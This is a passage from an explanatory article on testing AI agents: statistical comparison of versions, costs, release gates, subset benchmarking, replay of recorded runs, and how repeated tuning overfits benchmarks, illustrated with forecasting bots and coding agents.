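4. The developers take the difference between the new version's score and the production system's score on each question, and bootstrap those differences to get an interval.
5. They adopt the change, drop it or collect more evidence.

The production system scored 0.1217 in FutureSearch's published comparison. A new version that scored 0.1177, with a margin of ±0.003 on the difference, would be a clear improvement. With the same margin, a score of 0.1207 could mean a small loss or a useful gain.

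If the developers compare every candidate with one stored run of the production system, luck in that run affects all the comparisons. If the stored run was unusually good, every candidate looks worse than it is. Running the production system again for each candidate avoids this, but it roughly doubles the cost.

### What the experiments cost

With a frontier model, each forecast costs about $1, so one pass over BTF-3 costs about $2,000. The newest models at maximum reasoning effort cost more than $3 a forecast, or over $6,000 a pass, and FutureSearch left them out of its published comparison for that reason. At those prices, some standard experiments become very expensive:

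| Experiment | At $2,000 a pass | At $6,000 a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One new version, run once | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Old and new versions, run once each | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Old and new versions, run five times each | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Every combination of three prompts, three models and two harnesses, run once | $36,000 | $108,000 |

A team with $20,000 a month can test ten ideas once each against stored results, or one idea with five runs of both versions. It can save money by trying each idea on a random sample first. By the earlier calculation, detecting a difference of 0.010 takes 330 questions, which would cost about $330, but detecting a difference of 0.003 takes about 3,700 questions, more than BTF-3 contains. A team could test several small changes together to see if they add up to a measurable gain, but it would not know which ones helped.

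### Building a better forecaster on BTF-2

Liptay and colleagues used the previous edition, BTF-2, to build a forecaster that beat every single agent they tested. They list five techniques:

- averaging several runs of the same agent
- giving the agent forecasts on related questions
- adjusting its probabilities to correct past over- or underconfidence
- first asking a version of the question with a longer scope
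- looking for biases in the agent's written reasoning and correcting for them

These are the results on the 1,367 questions that all the agents completed:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's forecaster | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 | $1.68 |
| Mean of four agent runs | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.081 | about $1.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 | $0.55 |
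| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 | $0.24 |

The mean costs as much as its four runs combined, two by Opus and one each by Gemini and GPT-5.4. The new forecaster leads Opus by 0.011 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.017). An agent would gain roughly 0.010 by correcting an error of 10 percentage points in its probability on every question.

The lead over Opus cost three times as much per question, and averaging four runs would have achieved about half of it for the same money. The average is therefore the more useful comparison, and the new forecaster beat it by 0.007 (0.002 to 0.011). Both have a refinement of 0.081, so nearly all of the new forecaster's advantage is in calibration. This suggests that adjusting the probabilities accounted for much of the improvement beyond averaging. Applying the same adjustment to the average of the four runs would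 test this, and might close most of the gap. Liptay and colleagues do not report what each technique contributed, and they caution that their forecaster may be overfitted to the BTF-2 questions.

A repeatable test also helps developers decide what to try next. Liptay and colleagues asked expert forecasters to examine 130 questions on which Opus had done especially badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the new forecaster. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. The researchers also ran the agent again and kept only cases where it made the same error twice, which screened out many one-off errors.

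One of these errors concerned the Nigerian university strike. Opus put the chance of a new strike at 72% in one run and 75% in the other, relying on the union president's warning that the next phase would be total. At the same press conference, the president had also said the union would meet again before deciding. Opus noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. The new forecaster gave 30%, partly because the union usually allows the government a few weeks after suspending a warning strike. No qualifying strike took place.

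The new forecaster also gave much more attention to how it might be wrong. A model ranked ten features of each written forecast and put this one in the top three for 38% of the new forecaster's answers, compared with 10% of Opus's. The difference may come from the new forecaster's answer template, so it does not show that such reflection improves accuracy. Instructing Opus to consider how it might be wrong and rerunning it on the same questions would be a more direct test, provided it followed the instruction, and would cost about $750.

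### Testing one component at a time

When a test takes months, a team has reason to put every promising idea into one release. If scores arrive in hours, it can test the ideas separately and drop those that do not help. The forecasting advice that improved Gemini's results on fixed summaries made no measurable difference when Opus did its own research, so a team using Opus could leave it out. That would shorten the prompt and leave one less instruction to check when the team next changed the model.

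After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the product's system prompt. It also said it would keep removing lines one at a time to measure their effects. Testing lines individually can miss those that do harm only together. Anthropic says the cap on reply length hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". A ten-line prompt needs ten tests to remove each line once, but 45 to remove every pair. Few teams can run that many, so it makes sense to test pairs only where there is reason to expect a conflict, such as between an instruction to be brief and an instruction to explain fully.

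### Tests for new abilities and old ones

Anthropic's guide recommends two kinds of test suite. A capability suite contains tasks the agent mostly fails, so there is room to measure improvement. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once the agent passes a capability task reliably, the team can move it to the regression suite.

Suppose the coding agent passes 12 of 40 capability tasks and 98 of 100 regression tasks. With a new prompt, it passes 20 and 93. The combined total rises slightly, from 110 to 113, but the separate results show that the agent may have gained a new ability and lost some reliability. A team whose customers depend on the old tasks might well reject the change.

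Anthropic advises teams to take tasks from bug reports, support requests and the checks they already make by hand. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, runs one suite for quality and another for regressions. Anthropic also writes tests for abilities its agents do not yet have, then runs them with each new model to see which abilities have become possible.

A test suite should also include cases where the agent should not take the action being tested. When Anthropic's developers tuned web search in Claude, they included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If they had included only the first kind, a version that searched for everything would have scored perfectly.

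Quick results are of little use if the evaluation has the wrong tasks. Qodo, a code-review company, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model had improved on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo had to build a new evaluation to see the improvement.

### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that a version must satisfy before it reaches users. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a design that keeps one official version and produces one candidate at a time. A program compares the two on each task and counts how many tasks went from pass to fail and how many went from fail to pass. If the candidate satisfies the gate, it becomes the official version. Otherwise, the developers discard it.

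An overall score can hide many such changes. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) examined two revisions to the harness of a video model, which is not an agent but poses the same problem. A gate that only required accuracy not to fall would have accepted both revisions, although they changed 11 and 214 test labels on a 506-test benchmark. One of the revisions repaired a real fault, so a large number of changes is a reason to look closer but not necessarily to reject the revision.

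Chance produces these changes too. In the earlier example, the coding agent's new prompt lost five tasks and gained eight. If run noise accounts for 0.10 of the variance, as assumed there, two runs of the same prompt would disagree on about ten tasks, five in each direction. A gate that rejected any version with a lost task would reject an unchanged agent almost every time. The team should run both prompts on the five lost tasks several more times before treating the losses as regressions.

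*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a gate that runs each case three to five times and counts it as passed only if every run succeeds (pass^k). The agent must pass every case that tests a safety rule, its authority to act, or when it should decline to act. For ordinary tasks, the threshold might be 95% of cases. The gate applies to each scenario separately, so strong results in one cannot compensate for failures in another.

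These thresholds are stricter than they look. An agent that succeeds in 99% of runs passes a case five times in a row 95% of the time, so it barely meets the threshold for ordinary tasks. With 50 safety cases, the same agent has about an 8% chance of passing all 250 runs. The gate can still miss a fault, because an agent that breaks a safety rule in one run out of ten passes all five runs of that case 59% of the time. The method also requires teams to keep every regression case they add, so the cost of running the suite and the risk of a false alarm grow over time.

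A team can check that a gate works by deliberately damaging the agent. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with 60 support tickets sampled from each of two sets. One damaged prompt left out key safety constraints, and the other biased how the application routed tickets. The gate stopped both prompts on both sets. Removing the constraints lowered the policy compliance rate by more than 90 points, a drop that almost any test would catch.

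The routing results are more informative. On one set, the biased prompt improved routing by 7 points and completed workflows by 3 but reduced policy compliance by 8, so a gate based on an average could have let it through. On the other set, no quality measure fell by more than 3 points, or about two tickets in 60. A gate that stops a version over such a small drop will probably stop many harmless changes too.

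*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed one application through 38 test runs in four weeks. The gate stopped a build that cited its evidence poorly. The tests also found that the application invented product features and lost context in long conversations, which its conventional software tests had missed. The demonstration is useful but limited to one application over a short period.

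The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 show how faults get past even a well-resourced team. One change reduced the model's reasoning effort. Anthropic had correctly predicted from its evaluations that this would make the model slightly less capable and much faster, which it judged a good trade, but users disagreed. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and the prompt change passed evaluations that were too narrow. A larger test suite might have caught both faults, but it could not have measured how much users would mind a less capable model. Anthropic said it would add waiting periods, a broader set of evaluations and gradual releases for changes that may reduce capability.

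### Statistical verdicts with AgentAssay

A gate has to turn noisy runs into a decision. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes adding a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. The software runs the agent repeatedly on a scenario and calculates a confidence interval for its pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the result for an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs is inconclusive, because the interval is about 79% to 96%. If the agent passes 180 of 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, so the verdict is a pass. The gate releases a version that passes, blocks one that fails, and sends an inconclusive result to a person.

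This many runs can be expensive. In Bhardwaj's example, 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 at $5 a run. To reduce the number of runs, AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s that checks the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the team wants to distinguish a healthy pass rate of 90% from a regressed one of 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the regression. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each passing run adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failing run adds ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693. The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to +2.89. Twenty passing runs in a row at the start are enough to pass the agent, and five failing runs in a row at the start are enough to fail it. By Bhardwaj's formulas, the test needs about 54 runs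 on average at either rate, roughly half as many as a test of fixed length.

In his experiment, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. This reduction is close to the best possible, because every agent passed every run and the test always stopped at the earliest point where it could pass an agent. An agent that fails occasionally would need more runs.

AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of the runs, which are sets of 14 numbers describing things like which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what it cost. The fingerprint comparisons reported a change in behaviour 86% of the time, while the tests based on pass rates reported none. But no pass rate had fallen, so the experiment does not show that fingerprints detect regressions. A harmless edit that made answers shorter could also change a fingerprint. Bhardwaj's tests with deliberately introduced regressions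 were still in preparation.

The headline saving of 100% comes from analysing stored runs without running the agent. This can show whether past runs broke a rule, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version for regressions requires new runs. His runs were also very short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, while a typical BTF-2 agent processes 80,000 to 200,000. AgentAssay's statistical verdicts use standard methods and should hold for longer tasks, but the size of the savings may differ.

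### Replaying recorded runs with Chronicle

When an agent makes a serious mistake, the developers may be unable to reproduce it, because a second run can take a different path. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each of the agent's model calls, tool calls and choices of next step. Developers can later replay the run, taking some of these steps from the record and running new code for others.

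In one test case, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The developers add a limit to the trading tool. The replay sends the model's recorded request to the new version of the tool, so the mistaken request is identical every time. The test checks that the tool refuses the order, and it fails with the old code and passes with the new.

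Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including a refund to the wrong amount and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code and a harmless edit. When they replayed every recorded step, including the tool's response, the test failed on all three versions, because the repaired tool never ran.

They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. The tests detected 51. Another 110 made no difference to the tool's behaviour on the recorded input, so no test based on that recording could have detected them. The other 31 affected details the tests ignored, such as a status label. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through, although some might let an unsafe action through on a different input. A team would need several recordings of a similar mistake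 to test the repair thoroughly.

The evidence is limited to six short incidents with simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. The method suits changes to the code around a model, but it is less useful for testing a new prompt or model because the recorded reply came from the old one. Developers can let the model run live during the replay, but its replies will vary and they will again need repeated runs. If the new version calls a recorded step more or fewer times than the old one, the replay stops with an error and the team has to make a new recording.

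### Running fewer questions: Meta's study

Another way to get faster results is to run only some of the questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies this with an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions written by the company's analysts, and a complete run takes about three hours. The study used 574 runs from 52 days, an average of 11 a day. Doing 11 complete runs one at a time would take about 33 hours.

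She and Lin used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to set up four methods, then tested how well each could estimate the full scores of the 287 later runs:

- Random sampling draws some of the questions and reports the pass rate on them.
- Caching skips questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the previous week and assumes the usual result.
- A fixed subset uses the same selection every time. She and Lin ranked the questions by difficulty using item response theory, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each.
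- Adaptive testing chooses each question in light of the answers so far. In its simplest form, it picks the question that the agent seems closest to having a 50% chance of passing, then estimates the results on the questions it never asked. A more elaborate form allows the agent to have several separate abilities.

The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, compared with the score from the complete run:

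| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Caching (approximate number of questions) | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate throughout. The fixed subset was only modestly more accurate than random sampling. All these errors are in addition to ordinary run-to-run variation, because the complete runs used for comparison were not repeated.

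Caching estimated the scores badly but ranked the runs well. With about 300 questions, its ranking had a correlation of 0.984 with the true one, slightly better than the fixed subset's 0.981. This is probably because caching makes much the same error in every run. If an agent passes a question 20% of the time and the cache always counts it as a failure, every version loses the same fraction of a point. A more serious weakness for regression testing is that caching skips the questions that always pass, which are the ones a regression suite needs. If a new prompt breaks one, the cache will keep reporting a pass until someone reruns the question.

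Meta deployed the fixed subsets, with 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Adaptive testing has to wait for answers before choosing the next question, but Meta's system runs questions in parallel. Adaptive testing also gives different versions different questions. With a fixed subset, developers know the workload in advance and can compare versions question by question, which makes it easier to find out what went wrong. For a team that wants to diagnose its agent as well as score it, these advantages are probably worth an extra error of 0.4 points.

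She and Lin also applied the subsets, without adjusting them, to 299 runs of five other groups of agents. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. In one group of 51 runs, however, the ranking from 200 questions had a correlation of only 0.51 with the true ranking, compared with 0.62 for random sampling. The average error in that group was not unusually large, so the runs' scores were probably close together and therefore hard to rank. Developers usually have the same difficulty when they compare small revisions.

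Older data did little to improve the subsets. At 200 questions, a subset based on 14 runs from a single day had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as a subset based on all four weeks. She and Lin think this may be because the agent was mature and changing slowly. They recommend recalibrating after any material change to the models, prompts, tools or execution system, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also advise running the whole benchmark periodically to check the subset's estimates.

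The study did not measure how often a subset misses a regression or leads to a different release decision, but this could matter. For example, if a change breaks three of the 519 questions at random, a subset of 200 has about a 23% chance of containing none of them. Rerunning the same subset would still miss the fault, because the other 319 questions never run, but a new random sample might find it. It is therefore safer to use a subset during development and the full set before a release.

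### Evidence on speed and quality

Anthropic claims in its guide that evaluations speed up development, and that teams with them can upgrade to a new model in days while teams without them face weeks of testing. This is plausible, and Anthropic has worked with many such teams, but the guide gives no figures. The teams with good evaluations may also have more engineers or more experience, either of which could explain the difference.

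FutureSearch's tournament results have the same limitation. When FutureSearch described its methods, its forecaster ranked first of 163 bots in the summer 2026 FutureEval season. This shows that developing on past questions can produce a strong live forecaster, but not how well the same developers would have done with another method, or how much of their success came from skill, spending or better models.

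The nearest independent evidence is *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build software-engineering agents and a survey of another 80. It found that teams increasingly define their evaluations early and use the results to guide each revision. Between 71% and 95% of respondents agreed with each of the five changes in working practice it describes, including this one. These responses suggest that the practice is spreading, but they don't show that it works, and the study had no comparison group. The interviews also showed that as writing code takes less effort, evaluating agents and reviewing generated code take up more of developers' time.

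No published experiment seems to have compared teams that use evaluation on demand with similar teams that do not. A company could gather some evidence from its own releases by taking changes with a range of offline scores, including some with no measured gain, and giving each one to a random half of its users. If the changes that scored better offline also worked better for users, the offline tests would be helping the company choose which changes to release. Each trial would take days or weeks, so the company could check only a sample of its changes this way.

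## Overfitting a benchmark in constant use, and checking it from outside

A team that gets scores within hours can test several changes a week on the same questions. It keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the others, so over months the agent comes to suit those particular questions, even if it never sees an answer. Overfitting is the part of the gain that does not carry over to new questions, and it makes the question set less useful for comparing versions.

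### How scores alone give answers away

Suppose a developer who knows nothing about 1,000 yes/no questions fills in 101 answer sheets by tossing a coin, and learns only the total score of each sheet. By luck, a typical sheet scores a little over one percentage point above or below 50%. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that all the sheets are slightly better than chance on these questions, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet gets about 60% right. On new questions, the same method of guessing would get 50%.

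Keeping or dropping changes to an agent according to their scores is a milder form of this. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measure how much information leaks from a data set by counting the possible sequences of answers it could have given. A team that has received k yes/no answers can have ended up with at most 2^k different agents. After twenty keep-or-drop decisions, it has therefore chosen among about a million possible agents, favouring the ones that happen to suit the data set. Most teams learn far more than a yes or no, because they also read the failures. A developer who reads ten bad forecasts about stalled bills and adds a line about legislatures has put a good deal of information about the question set into the prompt.

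### The best of twenty useless changes

Suppose a team tests 20 rewordings of a prompt and none of them has any effect. Each measured difference from the old prompt is then pure chance. If the 20 errors are independent and roughly normal, the best rewording will look better than the old prompt by 1.87 standard errors on average. With the spread estimated earlier for closely matched forecasters, that means:

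| Questions | Standard error of a difference | Average apparent gain of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,810 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |
| 300 | 0.0038 | 0.007 |

The second figure is larger than the 0.005 lead that FutureSearch's system has over Claude Opus 5 on BTF-3. There is also a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 will look significantly better at the 5% level.

The calculation assumes that the team reran the old prompt for every comparison. If it instead compared all 20 rewordings with one stored run, half of the variance in each difference comes from that run and is shared by all 20. The best rewording then looks only about 1.32 standard errors better on average, which is 0.002 or 0.005 in the two cases. But if the stored run was one standard deviation worse than usual, the best rewording looks about 2 standard errors better on average, and several useless ones may look like improvements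 at once.

Small false gains also add up. If the team tests useless changes one at a time, reruns the current version alongside each, and keeps whichever version scores better, it will keep about half of the changes, each with an apparent gain of 0.8 standard errors on average. After 20 tests on the larger set, the recorded gains total about 0.012, but the agent is no better than at the start. Running the original version against the latest one would show that much of the recorded gain is false.

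Repeating the test would not expose all of the overfitting. A change may really help on these 300 questions and do nothing elsewhere. That gain will reappear in every repeat, and the team can detect that it is limited to these questions only by testing on new ones.

Most ideas have some effect, and the highest-scoring of 20 is usually better than the old prompt. If the true effects average zero and vary about as much as the measurement error, roughly half of the winner's apparent gain is real.

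### Keeping some questions back

The standard remedy is to divide the questions before any tuning starts:

1. Split the set at random into a development set and a held-back set, keeping related questions on the same side.
2. Test ideas and read failures on the development set only.
3. Choose the winner from its development scores.
4. Run the winner and the old version on the held-back set, and report that difference.
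5. Replace the held-back set after a fixed number of such looks.

Several recent projects that tune harnesses automatically follow the first four steps. *HarnessFlow* (2026) splits each benchmark once, with a fixed random seed. For SWE-bench Verified, it uses 100 tasks during the search and another 200 only for the final evaluation. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches on 50 tasks from the same benchmark and reports the other 450 separately. The third step takes some discipline. In *MemoHarness* (2026), one harness reached 83.3% on Terminal-Bench partway through the search, but the final harness scored lower because the researchers chose it by its validation results rather than by the highest score on the held-out tasks.

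Holding questions back makes both tests less precise. If FutureSearch reserved 800 of BTF-3's 2,386 questions, the measured difference between two closely matched systems on those 800 would have a margin of about ±0.0045, and checking each version would cost roughly $800.

The limit on looks matters because repeated checks lead a team to overfit the held-back set too, only more slowly than the development set. If a team tests five candidates on it that are no real improvement and ships the one with the best score, that candidate will appear 1.16 standard errors better than it is, on average.

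Fresh questions avoid overfitting, and forecasting teams get them regularly. FutureSearch's August 2026 cohort has about 600 questions, so a team could tune on the June and July questions and confirm the winner on the August ones. A coding team can write new tasks from recent bug reports. Either team should run both versions of its agent on the new set.

A team can also demand stronger evidence when it runs many tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a new version has to beat the old one by about 3 standard errors instead of 2, and keeping the same statistical power takes nearly twice as many questions. FutureSearch's leaderboard has 36 pairwise comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.14%. The lead of FutureSearch's system over Opus 5 meets that threshold, since chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time.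 GPT-6 Astra's lead of 0.006 over Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 does not meet it, although the leaderboard marks that lead as significant at 5%.

Bonferroni's correction works when developers list their tests in advance. They rarely do, because they choose each idea after seeing how the last one did. Dwork and colleagues point out that corrections for a fixed list don't apply to tests chosen this way.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

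Their alternative is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which lets a team consult a held-back set many times without seeing it. For each new version, a program computes its average score on each set. If the two averages are close, the team receives only a confirmation. If they are far apart, the team receives the held-back figure with random noise added. For a version that gains 0.010 on the development set and 0.009 on the held-back set, the team would receive the confirmation. If the gains were 0.010 and 0.001, it might receive 0.002.

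The guarantee holds for questions drawn independently from one source. The number of accurate checks the set allows grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of checks that uncover overfitting grows no faster than the square of its size. Checks therefore use up the set's capacity for further accurate checks mainly when they expose overfitting, rather than when they confirm a result.

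That applies better to very large sets than to the ones agent developers have. It does not establish how many times a team can safely check versions against 300 questions, and the noise needed to protect a set that small could easily hide a difference of 0.005. The researchers' second algorithm, SparseValidate, is easier to imitate. It returns only a yes or no, such as whether accuracy reached a chosen level. A team could have a program run the held-back questions and report only whether the version passed.

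*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses public competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to improve their position. Its algorithm reports a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 0.005 and the best Brier score so far is 0.130. An entry that scores 0.127 gets 0.130 back, so its developer cannot tell a small improvement from a failure. An entry that scores 0.123 gets 0.125, because the algorithm also rounds.

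With this rule, the leaderboard's worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the Ladder's error bound by about 1.4. The competition host Kaggle then used a method whose error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, which is tenfold over the same range. Blum and Hardt attacked both methods with entries designed to exploit the feedback, and Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate while the Ladder's showed only a small bias.

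On real entries from a Kaggle contest, however, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, because little overfitting had occurred. The Ladder also does not report the small gains that a developer of a mature agent is looking for, so it suits a shared scoreboard better than daily development. Participants can also defeat it by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten automated searches running in parallel and pooling their results would count as ten accounts.

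### The ImageNet retest

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much of the progress was real. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, and then ran old and new classifiers on both. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Three of the ImageNet results show the pattern:

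| Classifier | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since 10,000 new images give a margin of error of about 1 point. Either the classifiers had adapted to the old images, or the new images were harder. If adaptation had caused the drops, the later classifiers should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. They lost the least, and the ranking stayed almost the same. Recht and colleagues also reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by picking the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely cause.

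This is good evidence that a field can reuse a test set for years and still choose the better systems, but it is less reassuring for someone tuning an agent. ImageNet's original test set has 50,000 images, so the best of 20 equally good classifiers would score above its true accuracy by about 0.4 points at most. On Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the gap could be as large as 10 points. An agent's prompt can also contain instructions that apply to only one task.

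### When software does the tuning

Overfitting should happen faster when a program makes the changes, because it can try many more than a person can. In harness evolution, a model reads the records of earlier runs, rewrites the prompts, tools or code around the agent, tests the result and repeats. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) says earlier studies found that this process tends to memorise the training tasks, and that the gains shrink or vanish on new ones.

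Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first let it search and report on the same 89 tasks, as earlier work had done. Then they split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. These are the average pass rates of the three models:

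| Tasks used for the score | Starting harness | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks as the search | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| 34 tasks kept out of the search | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The researchers take this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the experiment is better evidence that the search achieved little than that its gains failed to transfer. The search gained only 2 points even on its own tasks, and with 34 test tasks and two runs of each, the experiment could have missed a true gain of 3 or 4 points.

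Their other criticism is stronger. A search that tries five harnesses also attempts every task five times, and the pass rate rises to 79.0% if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. Running the starting harness five times and using the tests to pick a successful attempt gave 82.0%. Without this comparison, researchers can mistake the benefit of extra attempts for a better harness.

The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own harness as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent adapted to each game separately and the researchers scored it on that same game, so the result doesn't measure transfer to other games. A user who only wants one game solved would want the harness fitted to that game.

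In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) found overfitting in the text of a prompt. They tuned an agent on some hard Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested it on a larger set that included new ones. One of their tuning methods, GEPA, rewrites prompts based on records of past runs. It raised the pass rate on the tuning tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on the larger set the GEPA-tuned agent scored 54.5%, below the untuned agent's 56.8%.

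The percentages are consistent with 12 tasks and then 22, each run twice. If so, the shortfall is one run out of 44, which means nothing by itself. The prompt is stronger evidence of overfitting, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103 and much of it was lessons named after individual tasks. The researchers work for RELAI, the company behind the method that came out best, and their ranking of the methods needs to be confirmed by someone else on a larger set.

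The results of some searches do transfer. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports that the harnesses it discovered also worked on new text-classification data sets and, in mathematics, with models not used in the search. It also notes that people can read tuned code, unlike tuned model weights, so they can see a long chain of special cases or an answer written into the program. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) is less encouraging about agents that learn from their own experience. Whether a search generalises probably depends on how varied its tasks are. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* draws every training batch from five benchmarks in different fields, so an edit has to work for all of them at once.

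### FutureSearch's live record

A held-back set protects against tuning but not against mistakes that affect the whole benchmark. If every question comes from the same generator and every page from the same crawler, the held-back questions have the same faults as the rest. FutureSearch accepts that a team can overfit a benchmark it iterates against, and says this is why "the loop has to close somewhere we do not control". It relies on live tournaments for this outside check.

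In the summer of 2026 its bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's FutureEval season. By November it stood second of 284, with 5,784 points to the leader's 5,803. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people as well as bots, it ranked above the third-placed human, and in a contest on market questions above the second-placed one. On ForecastBench it was 19th of 506. Its results in MiniBench, the series of two-week contests, varied more:

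| Round starting | Rank | Entrants | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 2 | 111 | 578 |
| 15 June | 1 | 116 | 1,268 |
| 29 June | 1 | 132 | 733 |
| 13 July | 2 | 147 | 801 |
| 27 July | 6 | 162 | 813 |
| 10 August | 10 | 178 | 536 |
| 24 August | 4 | 180 | 948 |
| 7 September | 1 | 203 | 1,152 |
| 21 September | 5 | 234 | 705 |
| 5 October | 7 | 304 | 537 |
| 19 October | 17 | 407 | 565 |

Together, these results are strong evidence that FutureSearch has a good forecaster, because a bot that was merely overfitted to its own benchmark would not finish in the top ten in ten out of eleven rounds.

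It is much weaker evidence that a particular gain on BTF-3 carried over. The number of entrants nearly quadrupled during these months. In early June 578 points earned second place, while in October 565 earned 17th. A lower rank doesn't necessarily mean a decline, since 17th of 407 is a better relative position than tenth of 178. Luck also plays a large part in a single round. If scores vary from question to question as much as the spring winner's did, the total for a 60-question round has a standard deviation of about 250 points. By the same calculation, the 20 points that separated first from second in the summer season are negligible.

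Standings also change while questions are still resolving. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) listed the Metaculus Cup's top five as of 20 August. The leader had 661 points, and FutureSearch was not in the top five. In November the leader had 1,099 points and FutureSearch had 1,022.

The system may also have changed. FutureSearch describes its live bot as the system at the top of its benchmark chart, "allowing for productionization", and keeps the internals private, so outsiders can't match a live score with a benchmark score for the same version. On ForecastBench, the company lists whichever of its bots ranks highest, which is a small case of picking the best of several noisy results.

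Even with a fixed system and a fixed field, there are too few live questions to confirm small gains. By the earlier estimate, detecting a difference of 0.005 takes about 1,325 questions, or three to five FutureEval seasons. A team therefore can't use the tournaments to audit each change, but it can use them to find out that its benchmark has gone badly wrong, for example if a version that gained 0.03 on the benchmark starts losing to bots the agent used to beat.

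### The dispute over resolved questions

Several papers have claimed that language models forecast as well as the best people, but most of them relied on questions that had already resolved. In 2026, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the broader objection that nobody had reliably reproduced those results on live questions with a large sample.

They gave specific reasons. One system scored 0.0934 against the human crowd's 0.0952 on 177 past questions (lower is better), but only after its makers recalibrated its probabilities and not the crowd's. Without recalibration it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. A second system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the median superforecaster on two past rounds of ForecastBench, but its makers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. Their live test covered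 only 64 markets and included no superforecasters.

FutureSearch had itself published much of the original criticism of such papers. The closest it comes to a reply is that its server returns no documents from after the simulated date, its rankings on past questions track those on live ones, and it treats the live results as authoritative. It calls the record of bots against people mixed, because Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten every bot, including FutureSearch's own, in earlier seasons.

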